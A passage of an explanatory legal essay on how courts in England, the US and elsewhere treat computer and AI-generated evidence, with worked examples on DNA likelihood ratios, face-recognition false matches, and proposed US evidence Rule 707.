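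Suppose the manager counted the drawer at 9.15 on a summer evening and the cashier sent her message, "the drawer is short", at 9.40. The phone stored the time without the extra hour for British Summer Time, and the extraction software failed to add it. In the report, the time appears as 8.40, before anybody had counted the drawer. The prosecution could then use the message, whose wording nobody disputes, as strong evidence that she took the money. Under the Ministry's line, any new safeguards would not apply to the message.

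An extraction report can also mislead by leaving things out. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *6 February 2026 minutes* (2026) record its agreement with police chiefs that PACE does not require the police to download and reproduce the entire contents of every device they seize. That is sensible, since a phone can hold years of personal data. But the report may then include only part of a conversation, and the rest could change what a message appears to mean.

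The line between what people entered and what software produced would be better drawn for each statement in a document than for the document as a whole. The till report contains prices that staff keyed in and a total that the till worked out. The extraction report contains words that the cashier typed and a time that the software converted. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 already makes a similar distinction, covering business records in section 117 and representations made by machines in section 129. There would be more argument about where each part of a document came from, but only when somebody disputed that part.

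Levitt said that the responses showed no consensus on whether there was a problem, and that experts who favour reform could not agree on what computer evidence is. The Probable Futures response describes both rules that English law has tried, section 69 and the presumption, as outdated, because they were designed only for computerised records and documents, and criminal justice agencies now use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities.

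### How other countries would treat the same exhibits

Lord Arbuthnot cited Levitt's letter on France, Germany and India to show that stricter rules are workable, but the laws of those countries only partly support him.

India's rules are as strict as the letter indicated. Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, India's 2023 evidence statute, requires a certificate for a computer record offered in court. The certificate must cover conditions that include the computer's proper operation, and both a person responsible for the computer and an expert must sign it. The conditions closely follow section 5 of the Civil Evidence Act 1968, which England repealed in 1995. In *How Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam Has Transformed Digital Evidence*, Saxena (2026) thinks the statute has made a significant difference to digital evidence, and disagrees with those who see the new criminal laws as colonial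 statutes under new names.

The Indian certificate also gives the file's hash value, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. This is good evidence that the till report in court is the one the till produced. It doesn't show whether the till counted anything twice, because a hash value can be computed for a report with a wrong total too. A printed copy of the undisputed text message would also need a certificate, so India has the same problem with routine evidence that section 69 would create here.

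France has no comparable requirement in criminal cases. Article 427 of its Code of Criminal Procedure allows the parties to prove an offence by any kind of evidence unless a statute provides otherwise, and the judge decides according to personal conviction. Levitt described a rule that a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. That rule resembles article 1366 of the Civil Code, which gives an electronic document the same force as paper if its author can be identified and its integrity is secure. But article 1366 concerns documents such as contracts, not a prosecutor's till report, which a French criminal court could weigh without first requiring such proof.

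German criminal courts also weigh evidence freely, under section 261 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. Formal test protocols matter mainly for measuring devices such as speed cameras, where they make the prosecution's task easier. Since a 1993 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, a court can generally rely on a reading from an approved, standardised procedure without examining how the device works, as long as the court allows for a margin of error and nothing concrete suggests a mistake. This rule is close to the English presumption, but it covers only devices that an official body has tested, so it would not apply to an accounting program.

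Germany combines this with better access to records. In 2020 its Federal Constitutional Court held that a driver accused of speeding is in principle entitled to see measurement data that is not in the case file, without first pointing to a concrete sign of error. In the English breath-test case of 2017, Sir Brian Leveson took the opposite approach.

Australia and Canada were not among the countries Arbuthnot listed, but their statutes are more useful models for an English reformer. The presumption in section 146 of Australia's Evidence Act 1995, which several states have copied, applies only if a court could reasonably find that devices of that kind ordinarily produce the outcome in question when used properly. *Cross on Evidence* put the same limit on the English rule, but the Law Commission left it out. The limit would exclude an untried machine from the presumption, though probably not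 a popular till that goes wrong once in several thousand sales. Evidence that raises a doubt displaces the presumption. Section 147 makes the presumption easier to rely on for devices that a business uses, but not for documents prepared for legal proceedings.

Canada added provisions on electronic documents to its federal Evidence Act in 2000, the year England's repeal of section 69 took effect. One way to prove that a system has kept a record intact is with evidence that the computer was operating properly or that any fault did not affect the record, a condition very like the one England had just abandoned. The threshold is low because the evidence need only be capable of supporting such a finding. A party doesn't need even that evidence if the record was made in the ordinary course of business by someone who is not a party to the case and was not under the control of the party relying on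 it. A shop's till records would normally qualify when the state prosecutes a theft. An organisation that prosecutes on its own records, as the Post Office did, could not use this exception because it is a party. Canada thus requires more when the prosecutor owns the computer, but the prosecutor can prove that a record is intact without proving that the sum in it is right.

All of these countries have working criminal courts, as Arbuthnot said. But only India routinely requires a certificate, and none of the five comes close to requiring proof in every case that a program calculated correctly, so they provide little evidence about how burdensome such a requirement would be.

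### What the government chose

Ministers took several years to accept that the rule needed attention. In May 2022 the justice minister James Cartlidge said the government had "no plans to review the presumption", because it applied widely and could be rebutted (Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022)). The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the Ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a paper summarising the responses "in due course", and it does not appear to have done so since.

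In a speech on 10 March 2026, Levitt explained why the government preferred court rules to a statute. If Parliament got a definition wrong, it would have to wait for another suitable bill to correct it, whereas the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee can make rules quickly, test them in consultation and adjust them as technology changes. The committee's rules bind prosecutors and judges. Levitt said that the Lord Chancellor would invite the committee to introduce procedural safeguards and "ensure enhanced disclosure" where computer-generated evidence could determine an issue. She also promised to ask the Lady Chief Justice whether this could be done quickly.

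Chakrabarti withdrew Amendment 21 because of this, saying that "the devil will be in the detail of the rules". Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked for a more careful look at the presumption itself later. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 without either amendment. Civil cases were outside the bill's scope, and Levitt offered only to discuss them, so new criminal rules will not help a bank customer who disputes a cash withdrawal.

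The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). The draft is about "hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system". A till report, for example, contains both, since staff key in the prices and the till works out the total. The committee's agenda describes the purpose as encouraging compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility", meaning sections 117 and 129 of the 2003 Act.

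*The Criminal Procedure Rules* (2025) require a party using some kinds of hearsay to serve a notice that identifies the evidence, sets out the facts that make it admissible and explains how the party will prove those facts if anyone disputes them. Ordinary business records are exempt unless they were prepared for criminal proceedings. The cashier therefore gets no such notice about the sales entries behind the till report, but if she objects to them as hearsay, she must normally apply within ten business days and explain why. If the notice requirement also covered business records, she would learn which figures came from people and how the prosecution meant to prove them. That could help her if a colleague had rung up £20 as £220.

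The draft would not help someone whose till counted a sale twice, because neither section 117 nor section 129 requires proof that the program worked. The minutes do not reproduce the draft, and it may contain more than its title indicates. But the title and agenda suggest that it is much narrower than what Levitt promised, and neither mentions disclosure.

The committee may also have less power than the promise implied. In June, while discussing the regulation of expert witnesses, it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that question (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026)). The presumption of reliability is also common law, so by the same reasoning the committee could not abolish it. It could still set timetables, require notices and make parties identify the real issues early, which is much of what a disclosure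 scheme needs.

No new rule on computer evidence appears to have followed so far. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June and mostly in force since 5 October, leave the hearsay rules unchanged. The committee was due to meet again on 24 July and 2 October. Until it makes new rules or Parliament legislates, a court trying the cashier will apply the same presumption as the court that tried Seema Misra.

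## Why an AI system can work properly and still be wrong

The presumption of reliability is about whether a computer was working properly. That is useful to know about a till, because a till has a specification. It must count each sale once and add up the amounts that staff key in. If staff key in the right amounts and the total is still wrong, either the till has malfunctioned or its specification is faulty, and a programmer can in principle find and correct the mistake.

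Now suppose the shop did have a camera, and a blurred frame shows someone taking cash from the drawer a few minutes after the cashier left. The police run the image through face-recognition software, which picks out the cashier from a database of custody photographs. The database still holds her picture from an arrest years ago that did not lead to a conviction. She was on the bus home when the cash was taken. An engineer examines the software and finds no fault. It compared the thief's face with the cashier's the same way it compares any others, and the two are very alike.

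Developers of face recognition software train a program on a huge number of labelled photographs, adjusting its internal values until it tells people apart often enough, instead of writing rules for recognising a face. A system sold as right 99 times in 100 can get one face in 100 wrong and still be performing as promised. Proof that the system was working properly therefore shows that a match came from a process with that error rate, but not that the match is correct.

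Section 69 would not have helped the cashier here, because an expert could honestly have certified that the software was working properly. In *McKeown*, the slow-clock case, Lord Hoffmann called the section's purpose "a relatively modest one", since it did not require the prosecution to show that a statement was likely to be true. Elkington (2024) criticises the section for this in *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, focusing on bad data. But a learned system can be wrong even when the data and the program are both correct.

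### Stored, calculated, inferred, composed

Computer outputs differ in what somebody would have to prove to show that they are reliable.

| Output | Example | What "reliable" would have to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | A text message | These are the words the sender typed, and nobody has altered them |
| Calculated | A till total | The program applied the right rules to the right entries |
| Inferred | A face match | The system is right often enough, at the threshold used, on people and images like these |
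| Composed | A police report drafted by a language model | Each statement agrees with what happened or what people said, and nothing is missing that would change the meaning |

Someone who doubts a text message can check the recipient's phone, and someone who doubts a till total can add up the sales. But running the face search again would probably produce the same match even if the match were wrong. To check it, the police need evidence from outside the software, such as the cashier's bus ticket.

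PROBabLE Futures proposes a different scale, with three tiers of increasing scrutiny: regulated devices that follow fixed rules, semi-automated technologies, and complex probabilistic systems. This scale ranks technologies, whereas the table ranks outputs, and one device can produce several kinds of output. For example, a police body camera with built-in transcription records the sound but infers the words. The Ministry of Justice's distinction between generated and captured evidence puts the till total and the face match in the same category, although they need different proof.

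Software can make inferences without machine learning. Programs that interpret mixed DNA samples, for example, largely apply statistical formulas that their developers wrote. But the samples are often ambiguous, so even error-free code can give a misleading answer.

### What to ask about an inferred output

Face-recognition software converts each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are. Somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which two faces count as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. A claim that the software is "99% accurate" therefore means little without the threshold and the type of error it refers to. Someone who may have been wrongly matched needs to know how often the software matches the wrong person, which the rate of missed offenders doesn't measure.

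She also needs to know whether the scores are calibrated. A system that gives each of 100 matches a 90% probability is well calibrated if 90 of them are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, distinguishes calibration from accuracy in her 2017 article *Machine Testimony*. Roth points out that a program may rarely link the wrong person to a sample and still produce match statistics that are wrong by orders of magnitude. Many face-recognition scores are not probabilities, so a similarity score of 0.87 does not mean an 87% chance that the two images show the same person.

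Error rates and calibration depend on the people and conditions in the test. Roth notes that developers often test forensic software under idealised conditions, though courts rely on it most for samples that human analysts struggle to interpret.

Finally, updating a system may change its answer. A competent update to a till should not change a correct total, but an update that makes an inferring system better on average can still make some of its right answers wrong. A court therefore needs to know which version produced the result. Changes in method can have large effects. In 2015, prosecutors in Texas asked laboratories to recalculate some old DNA statistics, and one went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. The samples were the same, but the laboratories had changed their method of calculation, according to a 2016 report by PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president.

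### DNA mixtures and the Hillary case

A forensic DNA profile records which variants, called alleles, a person has at a set of places in their DNA. Everyone has two at each place, one from each parent. A laboratory copies the DNA many times and measures it, producing a chart of peaks. If the sample contains several people's DNA, their peaks overlap. When there is very little DNA, some alleles fail to appear ("drop-out") and stray ones appear ("drop-in"). The copying also creates small false peaks ("stutter") beside the real ones. A small peak may be part of somebody's profile or an artefact.

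Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix weigh up the possible explanations and report a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(these peaks, if the suspect contributed) / P(these peaks, if someone else did instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the peaks are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if he did not. To get the odds that he contributed, one multiplies the ratio by the odds based on the other evidence. If nothing else distinguishes a suspect from a million other people, then with a ratio of 335,000, the chance that the DNA is his is only about one in four. People often mistake the ratio for these odds. Criminal Legal News, describing a STRmix result for DNA on a gun, wrote that it was "540 million times more likely than not" that the defendant was a contributor.

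PCAST called these programs a major improvement on the subjective methods they replaced. In one Virginia case, a prosecutor told the jury that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in 1.1 billion, and the defendant was sentenced to death. A later paper made a reasonable case that the chance was closer to 1 in 2.

In October 2011 somebody strangled Garrett Phillips, aged 12, in his home in Potsdam, New York. Prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother and briefly lived with them. Judge Felix Catena's pretrial ruling, *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (2016), set out the DNA evidence. The tests covered dozens of samples from the apartment and excluded Hillary from every one that allowed a comparison, except scrapings from the boy's fingernails. The state police laboratory could neither include nor exclude him as a contributor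 to those.

The laboratory had the data run through TrueAllele, and the result was inconclusive. The prosecution later sent the data to John Buckleton, one of the developers of STRmix, who obtained a ratio of 526,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed. The lower bound, allowing for uncertainty, was 335,000, according to an account on STRmix's own website (STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*).

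Cybergenetics, the rival company that makes TrueAllele, blamed the threshold, which is the height below which a peak counts as noise. Buckleton had used the police laboratory's validated threshold of 50 units. Cybergenetics' *STRmix precluded as inadmissible DNA evidence in Hillary case* (2016) quotes the company's Mark Perlin, who argued that peaks between 30 and 50 units could help clear Hillary, and that STRmix itself would exclude him at a threshold of 30. The reply in STRmix's account is that at 50 units, three repeat tests showed eleven alleles matching Hillary's and none that were unexplained. Slides by Cybergenetics (2016) also report that an earlier STRmix figure fell from ten million to ten thousand when the analysts removed some stutter peaks.

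Both companies had a commercial interest in defending their products. Cybergenetics also claims that TrueAllele showed Hillary was not connected to the DNA evidence, which is a stronger result than the "inconclusive" reported in the ruling. But neither side alleged a malfunction. They disagreed about which peaks to count, and inspecting the code would not settle that.

STRmix also needs six settings specific to the laboratory that produced the data. The police laboratory had never tested the program on its own samples, so Buckleton borrowed values from elsewhere and told the court that this was only "next best practice". He set the drop-in rate at zero, though a higher rate would have favoured Hillary. Catena accepted that scientists generally regard STRmix as reliable, but excluded the result because the laboratory had not done its own testing. Catena later tried the case without a jury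 and acquitted Hillary, as the Associated Press (2016) reported.

Another reason for caution was that the boy's DNA outweighed the other person's by about 100 to 1. PCAST judged such programs reliable for simple two-person mixtures if the smaller contribution was not too low, and gave 10% as an example. In the scrapings it was about 1%, so a good record on ordinary mixtures was weak evidence about this one. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a later review for the US standards agency NIST, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) consider it inappropriate to apply a general statement about reliability to a specific case, and call for tests on known samples of similar complexity.

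Butler and colleagues also say that a sample has no single true likelihood ratio, because the number depends on the analyst's assumptions and the model. A laboratory can still test whether a program's ratios are too high on the whole by comparing samples with people who did not contribute to them. If the program's probabilities are sound, these people should get a ratio of k or more in at most one in k comparisons on average. This is because any set of peaks with such a ratio is at least k times as probable if the suspect contributed as if he did not. The probabilities of all such sets add up to at most 1 if he contributed, so they add up to at most 1/k if he did not.

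By the 3/n rule, testing a ratio of 335,000 in this way would take about a million comparisons with non-contributors. A computer can generate that many profiles, but comparing them with only a few mixtures would provide little evidence about other mixtures. PCAST found that of the two published tests of STRmix on known four-person mixtures, one had used only two mixtures and the other only three.

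Programs have disagreed in other cases besides Hillary's. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* describes a federal case in which the results from STRmix and TrueAllele both supported the conclusion that the suspect had not contributed DNA. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of that conclusion, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* compares STRmix with another program, EuroForMix, on mixtures whose contributors were known. In some examples STRmix's ratio was more than 1,000 times EuroForMix's, and in others EuroForMix's was more than 1,000 times STRmix's. Some results also supported the conclusion that a person had not contributed when they had.

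Both programs may be well calibrated despite such differences. Two well-calibrated weather forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day because they use different information. But a jury that hears only one program's number will not know how much that number depends on the choice of program.

Even a sound ratio concerns only whose DNA is in the sample, not how or when it got there. People can pass DNA on by touching the same objects.

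### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

NIST also runs the best-known tests of face recognition. The leading algorithms in these tests search millions of police photographs and put the right person first more than 99% of the time, provided the person is in the database and the pictures are good. Yet CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

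In a case that began in Fargo, North Dakota, US marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that her lawsuit accuses the police of treating an uncorroborated face match as sufficient grounds for arrest.

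Facial recognition software can score highly on tests and still lead to wrongful arrests, partly because of how investigators use it. A search can return the most similar face in the database, however weak the resemblance, which is useful for generating leads. But if the offender is not in the database, that face belongs to an innocent person.

In an invented example of 1,000 searches, the offender is in the database in 600, and the software ranks the right person first in 99% of those. The table compares always returning the top candidate with returning one only when the match score is above a high threshold. Because the images are blurred, that threshold also blocks about half of the correct matches.

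| | Top candidate every time | Only above a high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Offender in the database (600 searches) | 594 right, 6 wrong | 300 right, 300 with no result |
| Offender not in the database (400 searches) | 400 wrong | 4 wrong, 396 with no result |
| Share of candidates who are innocent | 41% | 1% |

The software is the same in both columns, and its supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy in either case. A detective who knows only the advertised figure cannot tell whether the candidate has a 1% or a 41% chance of being innocent.

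Something similar happens when the police scan a crowd for people on a watchlist. Elkington cites a finding by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology, that almost 90% of British police forces' live facial recognition matches between 2015 and 2023 were false, affecting 2,975 people. Most matches can be false even when the software is wrong about very few of the faces it scans. If 10 people in a crowd of 100,000 are on the watchlist, a system that wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000 will produce about 100 false matches and at most 10 true ones.

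The cashier's risk of a false match may also be higher than average. In 2019 NIST found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten or more, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences. If a threshold gives one false match in 1,000 searches for the people in the test, it could give one in 100 for people in her demographic group.

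Having a person check the match is a limited safeguard, because the software has searched the whole database for the face most like the offender's, so an innocent candidate will usually be a lookalike. A detective who compares the two pictures, or a witness who sees the candidate's photograph in a line-up, may make the same mistake as the software. Bank records or an alibi would be better evidence because they do not depend on what anyone looks like.

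Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treated a face recognition match only as a lead, but Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective relied on one to arrest him for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). PROBabLE Futures describes an Ohio case in which the judge compared a match to a tip from an anonymous informant. The comparison is good because a tip that is right 59% of the time is worth following up but is not proof.

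The dozen or so known wrongful arrests include only people who managed to show that the match was wrong. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often matches lead to the arrest of innocent people, even if it is small compared with the number of searches.

### Reports drafted by a language model

PROBabLE Futures says that police forces are increasingly using generative AI, including to help write reports and witness statements. It warns that courts could apply the presumption of reliability to these documents.

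It is hard to say what working properly would mean for a language model, which produces text that is likely to follow from its input and its training. Suppose an officer's body camera records the cashier saying "the drawer was short when he counted it", and the model drafts "she admitted that the drawer was short". The model has not malfunctioned, and its sentence is close to what she said, but "admitted" suggests guilt. The draft might also leave out her remark that the network had gone down that afternoon, because it seemed unrelated to a theft.

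A single error rate would not capture this. A face match is right or wrong, but a report contains dozens of statements, and its omissions and choice of words matter too. A count of invented facts per report could still miss the word "admitted". The best check is to compare the report with the recording, sentence by sentence, which is possible only if somebody kept the recording. A copy of the model's first draft would also show which words the officer changed. PROBabLE Futures wants any such document to state that an AI system helped to produce it, since otherwise the defence might never think to check.

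The officer who signs the report can at least give evidence about what happened. But if he read the draft before writing down his own memories, he may no longer be sure which details he remembers and which he read.

### Who is the witness?

When a person makes a claim in court, the other side can test that person's credibility. Roth argues that the law should let people test the credibility of some machines too. She begins with a man arrested near the US-Mexico border, who said he had been on the Mexican side. A border officer entered coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which placed a marker north of the border. The appeal court accepted that the marker would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it. Because a program had placed it, the court treated it much like a physical object, which needs only proof that it is what it appears to be.

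Roth objects that a jury can examine a knife for itself, but a marker that a program places on a map is useful only if the program was right. Lawyers distrust hearsay because the speaker may be insincere, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken. Roth lists comparable "black box dangers" for machines. Their design may lead them to give false information, their output may be unclear, or they may analyse the facts wrongly. An email program that only passes on somebody's words doesn't raise these dangers, so the person to test is the one who wrote them.

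One objection is that the people behind a machine are the real witnesses, because it can only follow their instructions. On this view, a defendant should be able to question the programmer, and a court should exclude the output if the programmer does not testify. Roth replies that designing a machine to observe events is not the same as observing them. She cites an appeal court's reasoning about an instrument that had tested a driver's blood for drugs. The technicians could report what the machine had printed, but they did not know for themselves whether the blood contained drugs. With machine learning, the developers may not be able to predict the output. Roth compares the programmer to an expert's doctoral supervisor, who shaped the expert's opinions but does not have to testify about them.

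Another objection is that machines do not think, so it makes no sense to speak of their credibility. Roth answers that the law tests credibility to reach accurate decisions. If a machine's output can mislead a jury in ways the jury cannot see, the law has reason to test it, whether or not the machine thinks.

The Hillary case supports both Roth and the people who would call the programmer to testify. Buckleton had helped to develop STRmix and had chosen its settings. His testimony revealed that he had borrowed some of those settings, which the defence might have struggled to show without him. But he could not say from his own knowledge whose DNA was under the boy's fingernails, and questioning him could not establish how often STRmix is wrong about mixtures of 100 to 1. Finding that error rate would have required running the program on samples whose contributors were known. In a later essay,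 *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth argues that the rules of evidence give litigants too few ways to test sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose.

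## Legal tests for admitting AI output

Hillary's lawyers could question John Buckleton about his borrowed settings because he testified as an expert. If a technician had just handed the court STRmix's printout, they would have had no witness who could explain those settings. American evidence law sets a demanding test for an expert's conclusion, but it is much less clear what test applies when the same conclusion comes directly from a machine.

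Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in federal courts and which many states have copied, governs expert testimony. The party calling an expert must satisfy the judge that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

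An expert who used face-recognition software to identify the cashier would have to pass this test. But the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules, thinks Rule 702 may not apply to a detective who testifies only that he ran the search and her name came up. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

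Two existing rules help the detective get his result admitted. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that it "produces an accurate result". The standard is low, because the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the result is accurate. Under Rule 902(13), added in 2017, a qualified person can certify this in writing, so no witness has to come to court to authenticate the record. The other side can still object that the output is unreliable, but only if it knows enough to do so.

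### What Rule 707 would require

In August 2025 the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) reproduces the rule's two-sentence text.

The rule begins with the term "machine-generated evidence", which it does not define. The committee considered "computer-generated" and "machine learning" but tentatively rejected both. The committee thought the output of a sophisticated program needs regulating whether or not the program learned from data. That would cover DNA software that mostly applies formulas its developers wrote.

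The evidence must also be "offered without an expert witness". This covers a printout submitted with a certificate, or one presented by a detective who doesn't understand it. Rule 702 still governs experts who rely on AI.

The evidence must also be of a kind that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". The judge has to ask whether a person who reached the machine's conclusion would need to be an expert. A person would plainly need expertise to calculate a likelihood ratio from a DNA mixture, but probably not to add up a day's sales. The rule therefore might not cover a total from a till that counted a sale twice, or a false shortfall in Horizon's accounts.

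When evidence meets these conditions, the judge may admit it only if it satisfies Rule 702. The party offering it must therefore prove that the method is reliable, even if the other side has not questioned it.

The rule's second sentence exempts "the output of simple scientific instruments". The committee's note gave a mercury thermometer and an electronic scale as examples. A breath-testing machine is a much less obvious case. The committee rejected an alternative that would have exempted machines whose reliability the general public already knows, because it did not want public opinion to determine the rule's scope.

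The note also advises that when nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should usually find that the party offering them has not proved the method reliable. The party can overcome this by showing how the developers trained the system and that validation studies found a low error rate. This exception is sensible because a face-recognition system that nobody can explain may still have a known rate of false matches.

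### The comments and the second draft

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The lawyer Thomas Allman, who opposed Rule 707, reported in written testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026) that he had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The Department of Justice told the committee in May that the problem had not yet arisen and that it would prefer to have no Rule 707. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were seeing it too. Allman's search is weak evidence against them, because when nobody objects to a printout, the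 judge has no reason to write an opinion about admitting it.

The wording drew wider criticism. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, called the term "machine-generated" vast and vague, and pointed out that it literally covers an ordinary computer printout (WLF 2026). The American Association for Justice also thought the rule too broad, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an account of the debate by the law firm Proskauer. In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a Florida lawyer objected to the rule's premise, arguing that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. That may be true, but Rule 707 depends only on whether the output does an expert's work.

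The Foundation also argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence, because a party that now feels obliged to call an expert might read it as permission to offer the machine's answer alone. If judges already refuse such evidence, a rule describing how to admit it could lead them to admit more of it. But Andrea Roth, who advised the committee, told its May meeting that a judge could now admit software's analysis of a phone through a lay witness without applying Rule 702. If she is right, the rule would add a test where there is none.

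The committee responded to many of these criticisms with a new draft in May 2026:

| | Published in August 2025 | Redrafted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence", undefined | The product of artificial intelligence, defined as in a 2020 statute |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but other proof may do in exceptional circumstances |
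| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule | Required |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a court accepts them without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

The definition covers a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards objectives set by people. This clarifies that emails and data extracted from phones are outside the rule, but it drops some of what the committee had wanted six months earlier. A DNA program that calculates a likelihood ratio with written formulas may not be making a prediction, so its maker could argue that the rule does not apply.

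The committee preferred this draft to two others that would always have required an expert. It then decided unanimously to keep studying the rule instead of publishing it again. The committee above it, which approves drafts for publication, took no action in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that includes corporate defendants, says in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask whether the rule was needed. The committee does not appear to have decided to proceed since then, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin proposes using the law of hearsay instead.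 The committee thought hearsay rules probably did not apply because nobody can cross-examine an AI system, but courts exclude much human hearsay for the same reason.

The symposium was also due to consider a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or documents that look genuine. The issue with deepfakes is authenticity, so proof that an AI system is accurate would not help. Under the draft, a party who alleges a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fabricated. The other side must then prove that the item is more likely than not genuine.

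This resembles the English presumption and has the same weakness. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anyone could make the first showing if a deepfake is undetectable. Daniel Capra, who drafts for the committee, conceded the difficulty but suggested that the device a recording came from, for example, might reveal the fake. The problem still seems uncommon in federal courts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had met a deepfake challenge.

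### An enhanced video and a risk score

In *State of Washington v Puloka* (2024), a man charged with killing three people at a bar near Seattle claimed self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a phone video of the shooting that a videographer had sharpened with AI software. The prosecution's forensic video analyst found that the sharpened version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so at least 15 in every 16 came from the software. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but only by blending neighbouring ones, whereas this software added detail based on patterns learned from other videos.

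Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the AI-enhanced video. Washington's courts ask whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a new method, and he found that forensic video analysts did not accept this one. He wrote that it used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The videographer was an experienced filmmaker but had no forensic training and did not know which videos the developers had used to train the software.

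In a federal trial, Rule 702 would have applied if the defence had offered the witness as an expert, and Rule 707 if he had only described running the program. The defence would have had to prove much the same things under either rule.

Suppose the cashier's shop is in the United States and uses software that searches till records for signs of theft. The software gives her a risk score of 92 out of 100. The manager wants to tell the jury about the score, but he does not know how the software works. The table shows what each party would have to prove.

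| Requirement | The enhanced video | The risk score |
|---|---|---|
| It helps the jury | It clarifies something that matters and that the original leaves unclear | Jurors can learn what 92 means, such as how many people with that score had stolen |
| Sufficient facts or data | The phone recorded enough detail for the software to work from | The till records are accurate, and the software learned from proven thefts |
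| Reliable method | When testers blurred sharp videos, the software restored the real details and rarely invented any | Among employees the software had not learned from, high scorers had usually stolen |
| Reliable application | The tests included dark, shaky phone footage like this | The tests included shops and working patterns like hers |

Puloka's lawyers would have struggled with the third requirement. A company that sells software to film-makers has good reason to test whether its pictures look sharp, but the jury needed to know whether the details were real. If the software turned a blur in somebody's hand into a convincing gun, it would have done well on a test of sharpness despite being badly wrong. The jury could still watch the original footage.

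The shop might find it hardest to show where the software's training data came from. If the developers counted everyone dismissed over a till shortfall as a thief, the software learned to predict whom managers blame. Testing it against more dismissals would make it look accurate. Even a well-tested score could be excluded under a separate rule, which generally bars evidence that a person has the character of someone who would commit the offence.

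Rule 707 would have little effect on the best-known risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American judges mostly use them in bail and sentencing decisions, where the Federal Rules of Evidence generally do not apply.

### Does the English presumption cover an inference?

The note to the second draft suggests warning jurors that evidence "should not be assumed to be reliable" just because a machine produced it. English criminal courts start by presuming that the machine was working. No reported English decision appears to settle whether that presumption extends to a face match or any other inference by a machine-learning system.

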